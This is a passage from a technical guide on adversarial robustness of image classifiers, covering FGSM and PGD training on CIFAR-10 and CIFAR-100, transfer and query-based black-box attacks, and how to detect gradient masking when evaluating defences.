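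Classifiers trained with recent one-step methods are nearly as robust as PGD-trained ones. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, reaches 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 43 minutes of training. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 26.6%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training.

Teymourian and colleagues focus on detecting the collapse early. They measure the cosine between the gradient that produced the attacked image and the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes nearly all of this, so the check adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

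The SORA training method uses a similar measure to shorten the attack step when the loss curves. On CIFAR-10 it chose the longest step allowed almost throughout, because the loss curved little. The accuracy gap between SORA and training with larger noise was much wider on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack and training with larger noise reached 1.9%. A remedy that works on CIFAR may therefore fail on other image datasets.

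Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on the validation images falls more than eight points below its best value. The training method also has two loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images similar. Over four runs, the full method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. Without the resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. No reset was needed on CIFAR-100, so the result there comes from the loss terms alone.

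The two collapsed networks both had a clean accuracy of about 92.5%. Their accuracy was about 25% under 50-step PGD, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was about 13 points higher than that of the runs that did not collapse, which should have raised suspicion.

Four successful runs are too few to show that the resets always work. Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail to rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average deteriorates too. Pan helped develop LIET, the benchmark and this remedy, so tests by other groups would make the ranking more convincing.

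### Ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-100

Results for ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers are easy to find but often hard to interpret. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Podder and Ghosh attacked small networks trained for five epochs. Accuracy under FGSM was 12% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. The attack budget was 0.1 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, or about 25 pixel levels, which is three times the usual budget.

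How the two networks' robustness compares depends on chance accuracy and clean accuracy, so accuracies under attack of 12% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100 do not by themselves show that the CIFAR-100 network is three times as fragile. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so 12% is barely above chance, while 4% is four times chance. The table of attack results does not list clean accuracy. If it were 70% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100, the networks would have kept 17% and 11% of it. If the CIFAR-100 figure were only 20%, that network would have kept 20% of it and would look like the more robust of the two.

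*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* does list clean accuracy, but has a different problem. It covers budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 and gives only the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack. These are the CIFAR-100 results in per cent:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.2 | 7.7 to 24.0 | 6.5 to 22.4 | 12.3 to 24.1 |
| DenseNet | 66.1 | 4.8 to 21.2 | 5.6 to 21.7 | 4.8 to 21.2 |
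| MobileNet | 61.1 | 3.5 to 17.8 | 4.1 to 17.0 | 11.0 to 17.8 |

On the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness level. Random noise of that size should leave accuracy almost unchanged, yet the ResNet50 scores 73.2% on clean images and at most 24.1% with noise. Something other than the perturbation, perhaps a difference in preprocessing, probably caused most of the drop. Running the attack code with ε set to zero would show whether it did. The CIFAR-10 results have the same problem, with the ResNet50 scoring 92.4% on clean images and at most 51.2% with noise.

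Neither study therefore gives a usable CIFAR-100 counterpart to Mądry's rows for ordinary classifiers. A tester who needs one can measure it with FGSM and 20-step PGD at ε = 8. PGD will probably bring accuracy close to zero, as it does on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-100

The evidence is much better for adversarially trained networks. Pan and Yao ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although they tested with PGD and AutoAttack, not FGSM. In this table, the percentage in brackets is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

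| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.5 | 21.2 (54%) | 16.6 (42%) |
| FGSM, random start | 49.0 | 27.3 (56%) | 21.4 (44%) |
| FGSM, larger noise | 53.2 | 30.4 (57%) | 24.9 (47%) |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 54.6 | 30.9 (57%) | 25.4 (46%) |
| LIET | 50.5 | 32.4 (64%) | 26.6 (53%) |
| PGD | 57.6 | 31.9 (55%) | 26.9 (47%) |

Kurakin and colleagues used this ratio in 2016 to compare networks of different sizes, because larger networks also had higher clean accuracy. It also helps compare datasets, since clean accuracy differs between them too. AutoAttack lowers the PGD-trained networks' accuracy by about 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-10 network keeps 61% of its clean accuracy and the CIFAR-100 network only 47%.

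Accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 partly because the network has 99 wrong classes to avoid instead of nine, and some are very similar to the true one. But 26.9% on CIFAR-100 is about 27 times the accuracy of guessing, while 50.5% on CIFAR-10 is about five times.

The larger number of classes also makes PGD a less reliable measure of robustness. For the PGD-trained network, AutoAttack finds 3.7 points more errors than 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points more on CIFAR-100. These gaps are 7% and 16% of the accuracy under PGD, respectively. PGD's use of the cross-entropy loss probably contributes to the difference, since Xie and colleagues also found that attacks using this loss missed more errors on CIFAR-100. Accuracy measured with PGD alone therefore needs a wider margin for error on CIFAR-100.

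A training method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on CIFAR-100. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, reaches 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, almost the same as PGD training. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 14.4%, below even plain FGSM training. Pan attributes the failure to a penalty that is too strong for the harder dataset.

Weight averaging also protects less well on CIFAR-100. In the benchmark runs Pan examined, where the current weights had already collapsed, the averaged weights later collapsed in 4 of 11 runs on CIFAR-10 and all 9 on CIFAR-100. A tester who has checked a training method on CIFAR-10 still has to check for catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-100.

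The ratio can mislead when clean accuracy differs between networks on the same dataset, so readers also need the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, LIET keeps 53% of its clean accuracy and PGD training keeps 47%, but the PGD-trained network classifies slightly more images correctly under AutoAttack and is seven points more accurate without an attack. LIET has the higher ratio only because its clean accuracy is lower. A network that predicts the same class for every image has a ratio of 100% but is useless.

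## Black-box tests by transfer and by query

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can run FGSM and iterative FGSM with gradients from a source network, or with estimates from querying the target. Accuracy measured this way can be far higher than robust accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test, changing only the source network lowered the target's accuracy from 80.8% to 27.9%.

### The transfer procedure

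The attacker's knowledge limits the choice of source model. Mądry and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training images and the rough architecture. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) assume much less when they attack commercial services, where the attacker sees only the label the target returns for each submitted image.

The test has four steps:

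1. Train a source network on the same classes, without using the target's weights.
2. Attack the source on every test image at the chosen ε, using only the source's gradients.
3. Round the final images to whole brightness levels and save them.
4. Run the saved images through the target and count the correct answers.

White-box code needs two changes before it can run a pure transfer test. First, it may count an image as an error if the network misclassifies it at any step. A pure transfer test counts only the final image, because checking each step against the target takes a query. Second, the code may stop working on an image as soon as the image fools the network. A transfer attack should run all its steps, because an image that has barely crossed the source's decision boundary may not have crossed the target's.

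A result from Mądry and colleagues supports this. They attacked their wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 30 steps on Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the true class's score with the highest wrong one. Using the network's own gradients lowered its accuracy to 46.8%, about the same as under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 78.7% when the gradients came from a twin, a network with the same design and training but different random starting weights. Seven steps of ordinary PGD on a twin lowered it to 64.2%. Carlini and Wagner's loss usually stops changing once a wrong class is ahead, so the images it produces probably lie close to the source network's decision boundary.

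The simplest score is the target's accuracy over all test images. Kurakin and colleagues also report a transfer rate, which covers only the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The two scores can rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack fools the source on 400 of 1,000 images, and 240 of those also fool the target, a transfer rate of 60%. Another attack fools the source on 900 images and the target on 450 of them, a rate of 50%. The second attack has the lower transfer rate, even though almost twice as many of its images fool both models.

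### Mądry's transfer results on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues tested every combination of their small and wide networks with ordinary, FGSM and PGD training, at ε = 8. The source and target networks always had independent starting weights. Each cell gives the target's accuracy (%) on FGSM images, then on seven-step PGD images.

| Target | Source: small, ordinary | Small, FGSM-trained | Small, PGD-trained | Wide, ordinary | Wide, FGSM-trained | Wide, PGD-trained |
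|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 32.9 / 6.6 | 74.0 / 71.6 | 73.7 / 71.8 | 27.6 / 1.4 | 71.8 / 51.4 | 76.6 / 75.6 |
| Small, FGSM-trained | 64.2 / 66.3 | 90.7 / 40.3 | 60.9 / 58.4 | 61.5 / 65.4 | 90.2 / 26.8 | 67.3 / 66.2 |
| Small, PGD-trained | 77.1 / 78.1 | 78.1 / 78.2 | 60.2 / 57.7 | 77.0 / 77.9 | 77.9 / 78.1 | 66.3 / 65.2 |
| Wide, ordinary | 34.9 / 10.9 | 78.7 / 79.6 | 80.2 / 79.1 | 21.3 / 0.0 | 75.8 / 51.3 | 80.6 / 79.7 |
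| Wide, FGSM-trained | 64.5 / 67.6 | 93.6 / 51.7 | 69.1 / 67.4 | 53.7 / 56.5 | 92.2 / 0.0 | 72.8 / 71.6 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 85.8 / 86.4 | 86.6 / 86.8 | 73.3 / 72.1 | 85.6 / 86.0 | 86.2 / 86.3 | 67.0 / 64.2 |

Keeping the weights secret does not protect an ordinary network. Adversarial images made using the wide ordinary network reduce the small ordinary network's accuracy to 27.6% with FGSM and 1.4% with PGD, almost the same as the 27.5% and 1.2% from attacks that use the small network's own gradients.

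How well a transfer attack works on the wide PGD-trained target depends mainly on how the source model was trained. The target has 87.3% accuracy on clean images. PGD images from an ordinarily trained copy reduce this by only 1.3 points, to 86.0%, so a tester who used only that source would conclude that the attack hardly works. PGD images from a separate PGD-trained copy reduce it by 23.1 points, to 64.2%, and a white-box attack using the target's own gradients reduces it by 37.3 points, to 50.0%.

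A poorly chosen source can make a network look far more robust than it is. The wide FGSM-trained network has 0% accuracy under white-box PGD, but it keeps between 56.5% and 71.6% against PGD images from the ordinary and PGD-trained sources. Only images from the FGSM-trained sources lower its accuracy further, and those from the twin reduce it to zero.

PGD-trained sources are not generally stronger, either. The wide ordinary network is still about 80% accurate on their images, although images from another ordinary network fool it easily.

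Mądry and colleagues conclude that stronger adversarial training and larger networks make attacks transfer less. As evidence, they measured the angle between the gradients of two networks on the same handwritten digit. The gradients were somewhat aligned for two ordinary networks and much less aligned for two FGSM-trained networks.

The CIFAR-10 evidence about network size is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On PGD images from a twin, the small PGD-trained network scores 57.7% and the wide one 64.2%, but both keep about 73% of their clean accuracy, which was higher for the wide one to begin with. Between ordinarily trained twins, the attack was more successful on the wide network, leaving it at zero accuracy compared with 6.6% for the small one.

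### Why a twin's gradients can work better than the target's own

The wide ordinary network is less accurate on adversarial images made with its twin's gradients (21.3% under FGSM, 0.0% under PGD) than on those made with its own (32.7% and 4.1%). The PGD difference is about 400 of 10,000 images, too many to be chance. Mądry and colleagues do not explain it.

One possible cause is that the gradient at the clean image is misleading. Adding a small random move before the gradient step lowered this network's accuracy under white-box FGSM from 32.7% to 25.1%, so the gradient at a nearby point gives a stronger attack. A twin's gradient also has irregularities, but they may differ from the target's. This explains the FGSM result better than the PGD result, since PGD starts from a random point and computes a new gradient at every step.

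Vanishing gradients are another possible explanation. An ordinary network may give the true class a probability so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The sign is then also zero, so the attack's steps don't change the image, however many it takes. That would fit the small drop in accuracy, from 4.1% to 3.5%, when the white-box attack went from 7 to 20 steps. But if the attack on the twin had also stalled on 4% of the images, those images would have reached the target almost unchanged, and the target would have classified most of them correctly. The target's accuracy was 0.0%, so this explanation works only if the twin and the target differed a good deal.

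This difference is possible because the white-box and transfer tests may have attacked different copies. A tester who sees this pattern can settle the question by counting zero gradient entries on the surviving images and repeating the white-box attack with a different loss.

Whatever the cause, the twin's adversarial images are within the budget, so they show that this network's robust accuracy is nearly zero. The tester should count an image as an error if any attack, white-box or black-box, fools the target. A transfer attack that fools the target more often than the white-box attack is also a sign that the white-box attack is missing errors.

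### Choosing the source

The easiest rule to draw from Mądry's table is to train the source the same way as the target. Na and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2017 with 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16. They trained their target on one-step adversarial images. It had 55.8% accuracy against iterative FGSM images from an ordinary source and 28.5% against images from a source trained the same way as the target.

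The rule failed on their 110-layer networks. They attacked six targets with iterative FGSM images from seven sources, again at ε = 16 and with different starting weights for source and target. The target trained only on one-step images had 70.5% accuracy against an ordinary source and 73.2% against a source trained the same way as the target. Its accuracy was lowest, at 27.9%, against a source that had also trained on one-step images from other, ordinary networks, and highest, at 80.8%, against the least damaging source. Here is each target's accuracy in per cent against the ordinary source and against the source that damaged it most.

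| Target's training | Ordinary source | Most damaging of seven sources |
|---|---|---|
| One-step images only | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| With penalty | 75.9 | 39.6 |
| With one-step images from other networks | 77.9 | 54.7 |
| With iterative images | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| With penalty and one-step images from other networks | 78.2 | 67.7 |
| With penalty and iterative images | 71.9 | 63.9 |

The network trained with iterative images ranks third over all seven sources, but a tester with only the ordinary source would rank it last. For four of the six targets, the most damaging source was one trained on images from several networks. Na and colleagues suggest that this training exposes a source to more varied perturbations, which makes its own attack images more general.

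Even with the best source, the transfer attack was much weaker than an attack using the target's own gradients. White-box iterative FGSM at ε = 4 left these six networks with 9.2% to 42.5% accuracy. Each network's accuracy was lower than under the most damaging transfer attack against it, even though the transfer attack had four times the budget.

Iterative images also transferred better when Na and colleagues gave source and target the same starting point, including ten epochs of shared training. With an ordinary source and a one-step-trained target, sharing the starting point lowered the target's accuracy on these images from 55.8% to 51.5%. With the roles reversed, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 45.9%. An attacker seldom knows a target's starting weights, so a source should normally have its own. Shared starting weights are realistic when the target's owner fine-tuned a public network, which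 the attacker can also download.

FGSM images can transfer between networks that share no training images. Papernot and colleagues trained five networks on separate sets of 10,000 handwritten digits, and at least 49% of the FGSM images made on one network fooled each of the others. Their budget was 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, almost ten times the usual CIFAR budget, so we can't infer much from this result about CIFAR at ε = 8. To simulate an attacker who lacks the target's training data, a tester can train the source on one half of the CIFAR training set and the target on the other, though both networks will then have lower clean accuracy than usual.

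### One-step or iterative images

A common claim is that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. It comes from ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 results mostly contradict it.

Kurakin and colleagues compared four Inception networks in 2016, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16. FGSM examples transferred 47% to 59% of the time and iterative FGSM examples 30% to 46%, an average gap of about 15 points. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's weights and advised attackers without access to the target to use one-step attacks.

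Much of the gap comes from the denominator, because iterative FGSM fools the source on more images. When Kurakin and colleagues counted the target's errors on all the attacked images, the average gap was under 5 points. Between two copies of the same Inception v3, the error rates were 52% against 51% in one direction and 52% against 50% in the other. These rates somewhat understate the difference between the attacks because they include images that the target gets wrong without any attack, about 22% for Inception v3.

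Their iterative attack was also oddly weak on its own source, with an error rate of only 73% to 79%. In their 2017 paper on momentum, Dong and colleagues fooled the source on at least 98.6% of images with ten steps at the same budget. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, so errors on clean images don't affect the results. FGSM still transferred better than the iterative attack in 10 of 12 pairings of ordinary networks, with an average success rate of 28.6% against 24.2%, so the ImageNet finding is real but small.

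On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack transfers much better than FGSM between ordinary networks. In Mądry's four pairings of such networks, accuracy is 21.3% to 34.9% on FGSM images and 0.0% to 10.9% on PGD images. PGD lowers accuracy more in 23 of the table's 36 combinations. In the other 13, FGSM is ahead by at most 3.9 points, and 12 of those have an adversarially trained target.

Na and colleagues also found that iterative images lowered accuracy more than one-step images in three of four pairings of 20-layer networks. Between two ordinary networks, accuracy was 16.2% under one-step images and 2.7% under iterative ones. The exception was an adversarially trained source attacking an ordinary target, where accuracy was 31.6% under one-step images and 60.1% under iterative ones. The exception remained when they swapped the source and target networks.

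The overfitting explanation has good support on ImageNet. As Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, plain iterative FGSM gradually fooled other networks less often. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, argue that adversarial images transfer better if the source network's loss is high throughout the region around them, not just at a sharp peak. Penalizing the size of the gradient near the image raised their average success rate on seven other networks by 5.3 points for iterative FGSM and by 7.2 points for its momentum version.

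Neither experiment explains why CIFAR-10 is different, but the similarity of the networks is probably part of the reason. Mądry and colleagues chose closely related networks because they expected attacks to transfer best between them, while Dong's networks had four different designs. Kurakin's results fit this explanation, since the gap was smallest between the two copies of Inception v3, though even there the iterative attack only matched FGSM.

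Differences in attack settings don't account for the rest. Na and colleagues used Kurakin's rule for steps and step size at the same budget, and on CIFAR-10 the iterative attack still did much better between ordinary twins. The remaining possible causes are the images and the networks. An ImageNet image for Inception v3 has about 268,000 values, 87 times as many as a CIFAR image, which may leave more room for changes that work on only one network. None of these experiments varied the image size to test this.

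On CIFAR, the iterative attack is the better default, but the tester should run both because FGSM requires only one extra gradient computation per image and is sometimes the stronger attack on an adversarially trained target.

### Adding momentum

Dong and colleagues wanted an iterative attack that keeps its strength on the source without losing it on other networks. Their momentum iterative FGSM, or MI-FGSM, moves each pixel value according to a running total of the gradients instead of the latest one:

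g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

The total g starts at zero, and α is ε/T for T steps. The raw gradient's size varies a lot from step to step, so the method divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to give it the same weight as the others when added to the total. The number μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the method is plain iterative FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and transfer was best near 1.

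Suppose a pixel value's normalised gradient entries over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2, in some small unit. Plain iterative FGSM moves the value up, up, down and up, a net change of two steps. MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4 and then 6, so it moves the value up all four times. If ε = 8 is split over ten steps, each step is 0.8 brightness levels, so these four steps raise the value by 3.2 levels with MI-FGSM and 1.6 with plain iterative FGSM.

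The running total smooths out changes of direction that depend on local details of the source's loss. Dong and colleagues measured the cosine between successive perturbations and found that MI-FGSM's direction was more stable. They also mention the simpler possibility that pixel values that keep moving the same way end up further from the original, making the whole perturbation larger. Their experiments do not separate the two effects. Running plain iterative FGSM with larger steps and clipping would help separate them, since more of its pixel values would reach the edge of the budget.

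### Attacking several sources at once

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. To attack K sources together, Dong and colleagues average their logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1. The attack computes the cross-entropy loss from the averaged logits and follows its gradient. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through every source, so using three sources triples the computation. Dong and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities or the losses. Averaging the logits transferred best with all three attacks on every ordinary target they held out. With plain iterative FGSM against Inception v3, averaging the logits succeeded on 72.1% of images, compared with 62.7% for probabilities and 63.1% for losses.

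These are their ImageNet success rates in per cent at ε = 16, averaged over the targets. The target was never among the sources.

| Sources and target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary source, ordinary target | 28.6 | 24.2 | 52.4 |
| Three ordinary sources, ordinary target | 40.1 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Six mixed sources, adversarially trained target | 12.3 | 15.7 | 33.7 |

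With three sources, iterative FGSM overtakes FGSM on all four targets. This fits the overfitting explanation, because a perturbation that raises the loss of three networks is less specific to any one of them. Momentum roughly doubles the iterative attack's success rate with one source and adds 21 percentage points with three.

The adversarially trained targets in the last row were trained on one-step adversarial images from several networks, not on PGD images. The figures are also not a guide to how much momentum adds on CIFAR-10, because plain PGD already brings the accuracy of ordinary networks there close to zero. Momentum has more room to improve the attack against adversarially trained CIFAR targets.

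Instead of averaging the sources, a tester can attack each one separately and keep whichever image fools the target. This requires one query to the target per source, which a strict transfer attacker can't make, but it gives the tester a tighter bound and shows which source produced the successful image. For a CIFAR target with an unknown defence, a reasonable set has at least one ordinary, one FGSM-trained and one PGD-trained source.

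Later methods achieve higher success rates partly by computing more gradients. The full attack proposed by Ge and colleagues runs for ten steps, each of which averages over 20 random points near the image and computes two gradients per point. That is 400 gradients per image, against ten for MI-FGSM, so the attacks use very different amounts of computation even when both run for ten steps.

### Training the source on the target's answers

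An attacker who can query the target can train the source model on the labels the target returns. The source model then copies the target, including some of its mistakes, and the attacker doesn't need a labelled training set.

Papernot and colleagues did this to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in 2016. They sent 800 queries to each service, trained a logistic regression model on the labels that came back, and attacked that model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The logistic regression model was far simpler than a deep network, so an attacker doesn't always have to know or match the target's architecture. But deep networks were harder to fool this way. In a separate test on handwritten digits, images made on other types of model fooled a deep network at most about 12% of the time.

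Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train a new source for each image they attack. The method runs in rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 images from a set that the target did not train on, and keep the 299 closest to the image under attack.
2. Ask the target to label these 299 and the image itself, and train a small source network on the 300 answers.
3. Attack the source with MI-FGSM and send the result to the target.
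4. If the target is fooled, stop. If not, add the failed image and the target's label for it to the training set, shrink the search region around the failed image, and train the source again.

Each failed attempt corrects the source where it disagreed with the target, and the smaller region makes the next attempt more likely to land where the two agree. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds if the source matches the target's label on every training image by a clear margin and the attack on the source keeps succeeding. If the target is robust on an image throughout the budget, no adversarial example exists, so these assumptions must fail at some point. The proof therefore doesn't justify treating a failed search as evidence of robustness.

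Chistyakova and Pautov report better results than earlier black-box attacks on ImageNet, including against vision transformers. On the CIFAR test set, the initial labels alone would take 300 queries per image, or 3 million for 10,000 images. A tester could avoid most of these queries by using the target model to label one fixed pool of 10,000 images and drawing every image's neighbours from that pool. Training the 10,000 or more small networks would then take the most computation.

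### Estimating the gradient by queries

An attacker who can see the target's probabilities doesn't need a source at all. The probability of the true class gives the loss, and small changes to the image show how the loss responds. For pixel value i, the finite-difference estimate of the gradient is

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small change, and eᵢ means that only pixel value i changes. After estimating every entry of the gradient, the attacker either applies the FGSM formula or takes one step of the iterative attack and estimates it again at the new image.

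This takes two queries per pixel value, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) points out. A CIFAR image therefore needs 6,144 queries per gradient. An ImageNet image at Inception v3's input size needs 536,406, which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives as the reason the plain method is impractical there. Using the loss at x itself in place of L(x − h·eᵢ) halves the number of queries but makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. *Prior Convictions* (2018) counts 268,204 queries for ImageNet on that basis, and the CIFAR equivalent is 3,073.

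A cheaper method changes all the pixel values at once in a random direction u and measures the slope along it. Averaging over q directions gives

ĝ = (1/q) · Σⱼ [(L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x)) / σ] · uⱼ

where σ is the size of the change. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) notes that for very small σ this is nearly an unbiased estimate, and that using more directions reduces its variance. The directions can have normally distributed entries or random signs, and the choice made little difference to attack success in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*.

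The table compares the costs on CIFAR, measuring the loss on both sides of the image.

| Attack | Queries per image | Queries for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, every pixel value | 6,144 | 61 million |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps, every pixel value | 61,440 | 614 million |
| Iterative FGSM, 20 steps, every pixel value | 122,880 | 1.2 billion |
| Iterative FGSM, 20 steps, 100 random directions | 4,000 | 40 million |

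A tester who runs the target locally at 10,000 images per second could finish even the 1.2 billion queries in about 34 hours, or in under four hours with 1,000 test images. An attacker who pays a remote service for each query could not afford either test.

FGSM can work with a rough gradient estimate because it uses only the signs. In the earlier example, where every gradient entry of a CIFAR image has absolute value 0.01, exact signs raise the linearised loss by 0.96. An estimate from 100 random directions gets only about 57% of the signs right, so the expected rise is 0.14. With 1,000 directions, about 72% are right and the expected rise is 0.42. Both rises are far above the typical effect of random noise, 0.017. The iterative attack draws new directions at every step, so some of the errors cancel.

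Random directions also help when the target rounds the probabilities it returns. In the same example, changing one pixel value by eight levels changes the loss by 0.0003. If the true class has a probability of 0.9, a service that reports three decimals would show no change. Changing all the pixel values at random by the same amount typically changes the loss by 0.017, which would show up in the reported probability. If the target returns only a label, neither estimate works directly.

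Query counts in published results are hard to compare with these because the attacks often use other norms. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* cites a 2017 attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan that fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 70% of images with 17,000 queries on average. Computing three full finite-difference gradients would take more queries than that. But their attack searches for a small fraction of pixels to change, so the 70% can't be used to estimate success at an L∞ budget of 8.

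An attack can also combine transfer with queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* starts from a source network's gradient, uses some queries to estimate the cosine between that gradient and the target's, and then biases its random directions towards the source gradient. Even a poorly matched source can save many queries. On a CIFAR image, a source gradient with a cosine of only 0.2 is as close to the target's gradient as an estimate from about 130 random directions. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes the combined method as more successful than its competitors on most networks, with fewer queries.

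## Checking whether high accuracy under attack is real

A network may keep high accuracy under attack because few damaging perturbations exist within the budget, or because the attack failed to find them. The attack can fail because of a fault in the test, which then needs to be fixed. It can also fail because of gradient masking, in which the network's gradients don't point to the damaging perturbations, and then a different attack is needed.

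### Causes of gradient masking

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types of useless gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguished in 2018: shattered (missing or incorrect), stochastic (random), and vanishing or exploding. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that ordinary numerical instability can also shatter gradients, so masking need not be deliberate.

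Non-differentiable preprocessing shatters gradients. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to run the real compression in the forward pass but treat it in the backward pass as if it returned the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image looks much like the original. An attack that leaves the compression out is much weaker. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested a network that combined compression with a layer designed to distort gradients. The best attack computed on the undefended network left 51% accuracy, while an attack that approximated both components left about 1%.

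Randomness inside the network changes the gradient from one run to the next, even for the same image. A single gradient may therefore be mostly noise, and averaging many gradients before each attack step reduces that noise.

A rough loss surface has a similar effect without any randomness. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps. An attacker can average the gradient over random points near the image or use an attack that needs no gradient. Catastrophic overfitting also bends the loss surface near the image, which is why FGSM fails on affected networks.

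Masking comes in degrees, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues, so a yes-or-no test can hide how much of a network's accuracy depends on masking.

### A gradient that vanishes in 32-bit arithmetic

Before the softmax, a network produces a raw score z for each class. The softmax turns these into probabilities p by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

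∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_(i≠y) pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives the true class a raw score of 110 and every other class a score of 0. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for each wrong class and exactly 1 for the true class. Every coefficient in the formula is then zero, and so is the sign of the gradient. As a result, FGSM returns the clean image, and PGD never leaves its random starting point.

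A smaller gap still removes part of the gradient. If the true class's score leads by 20, each wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which the computer can store. But p_y still rounds to 1, which removes the first term. The attack step is then computed only to raise the wrong scores, not to lower the true one.

The cure is a loss on the raw scores, such as the highest wrong score minus the true score:

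max_(i≠y) zᵢ − z_y

The gradient of the difference between raw scores doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. Using the difference between probabilities instead would not help, because their gradients vanish too. Another fix is to divide all the raw scores by a constant, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example, dividing by 10 reduces the gap to 11 and raises each wrong class's probability to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

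Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network that had 81.3% clean accuracy and a gradient with almost every entry equal to zero. PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 78.94% at all three step sizes they tried. With the raw-score loss, the same attack reduced it to as low as 40.28%.

### A randomised defence taken apart

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Its combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts the largest scores and then takes a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the defence at ε = 8 on 100 test images from each dataset, adding one technique at a time. The table gives accuracy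 in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, with images made on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more averaging, tuned steps and a raw-score loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while generating the attack images. The full defence misclassified many of those images, so CrossMax had mostly been keeping the attack from finding damaging perturbations rather than preventing them. The exact values are uncertain, with standard deviations of around two to four percentage points, but the fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large to be noise.

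### Faults in the test

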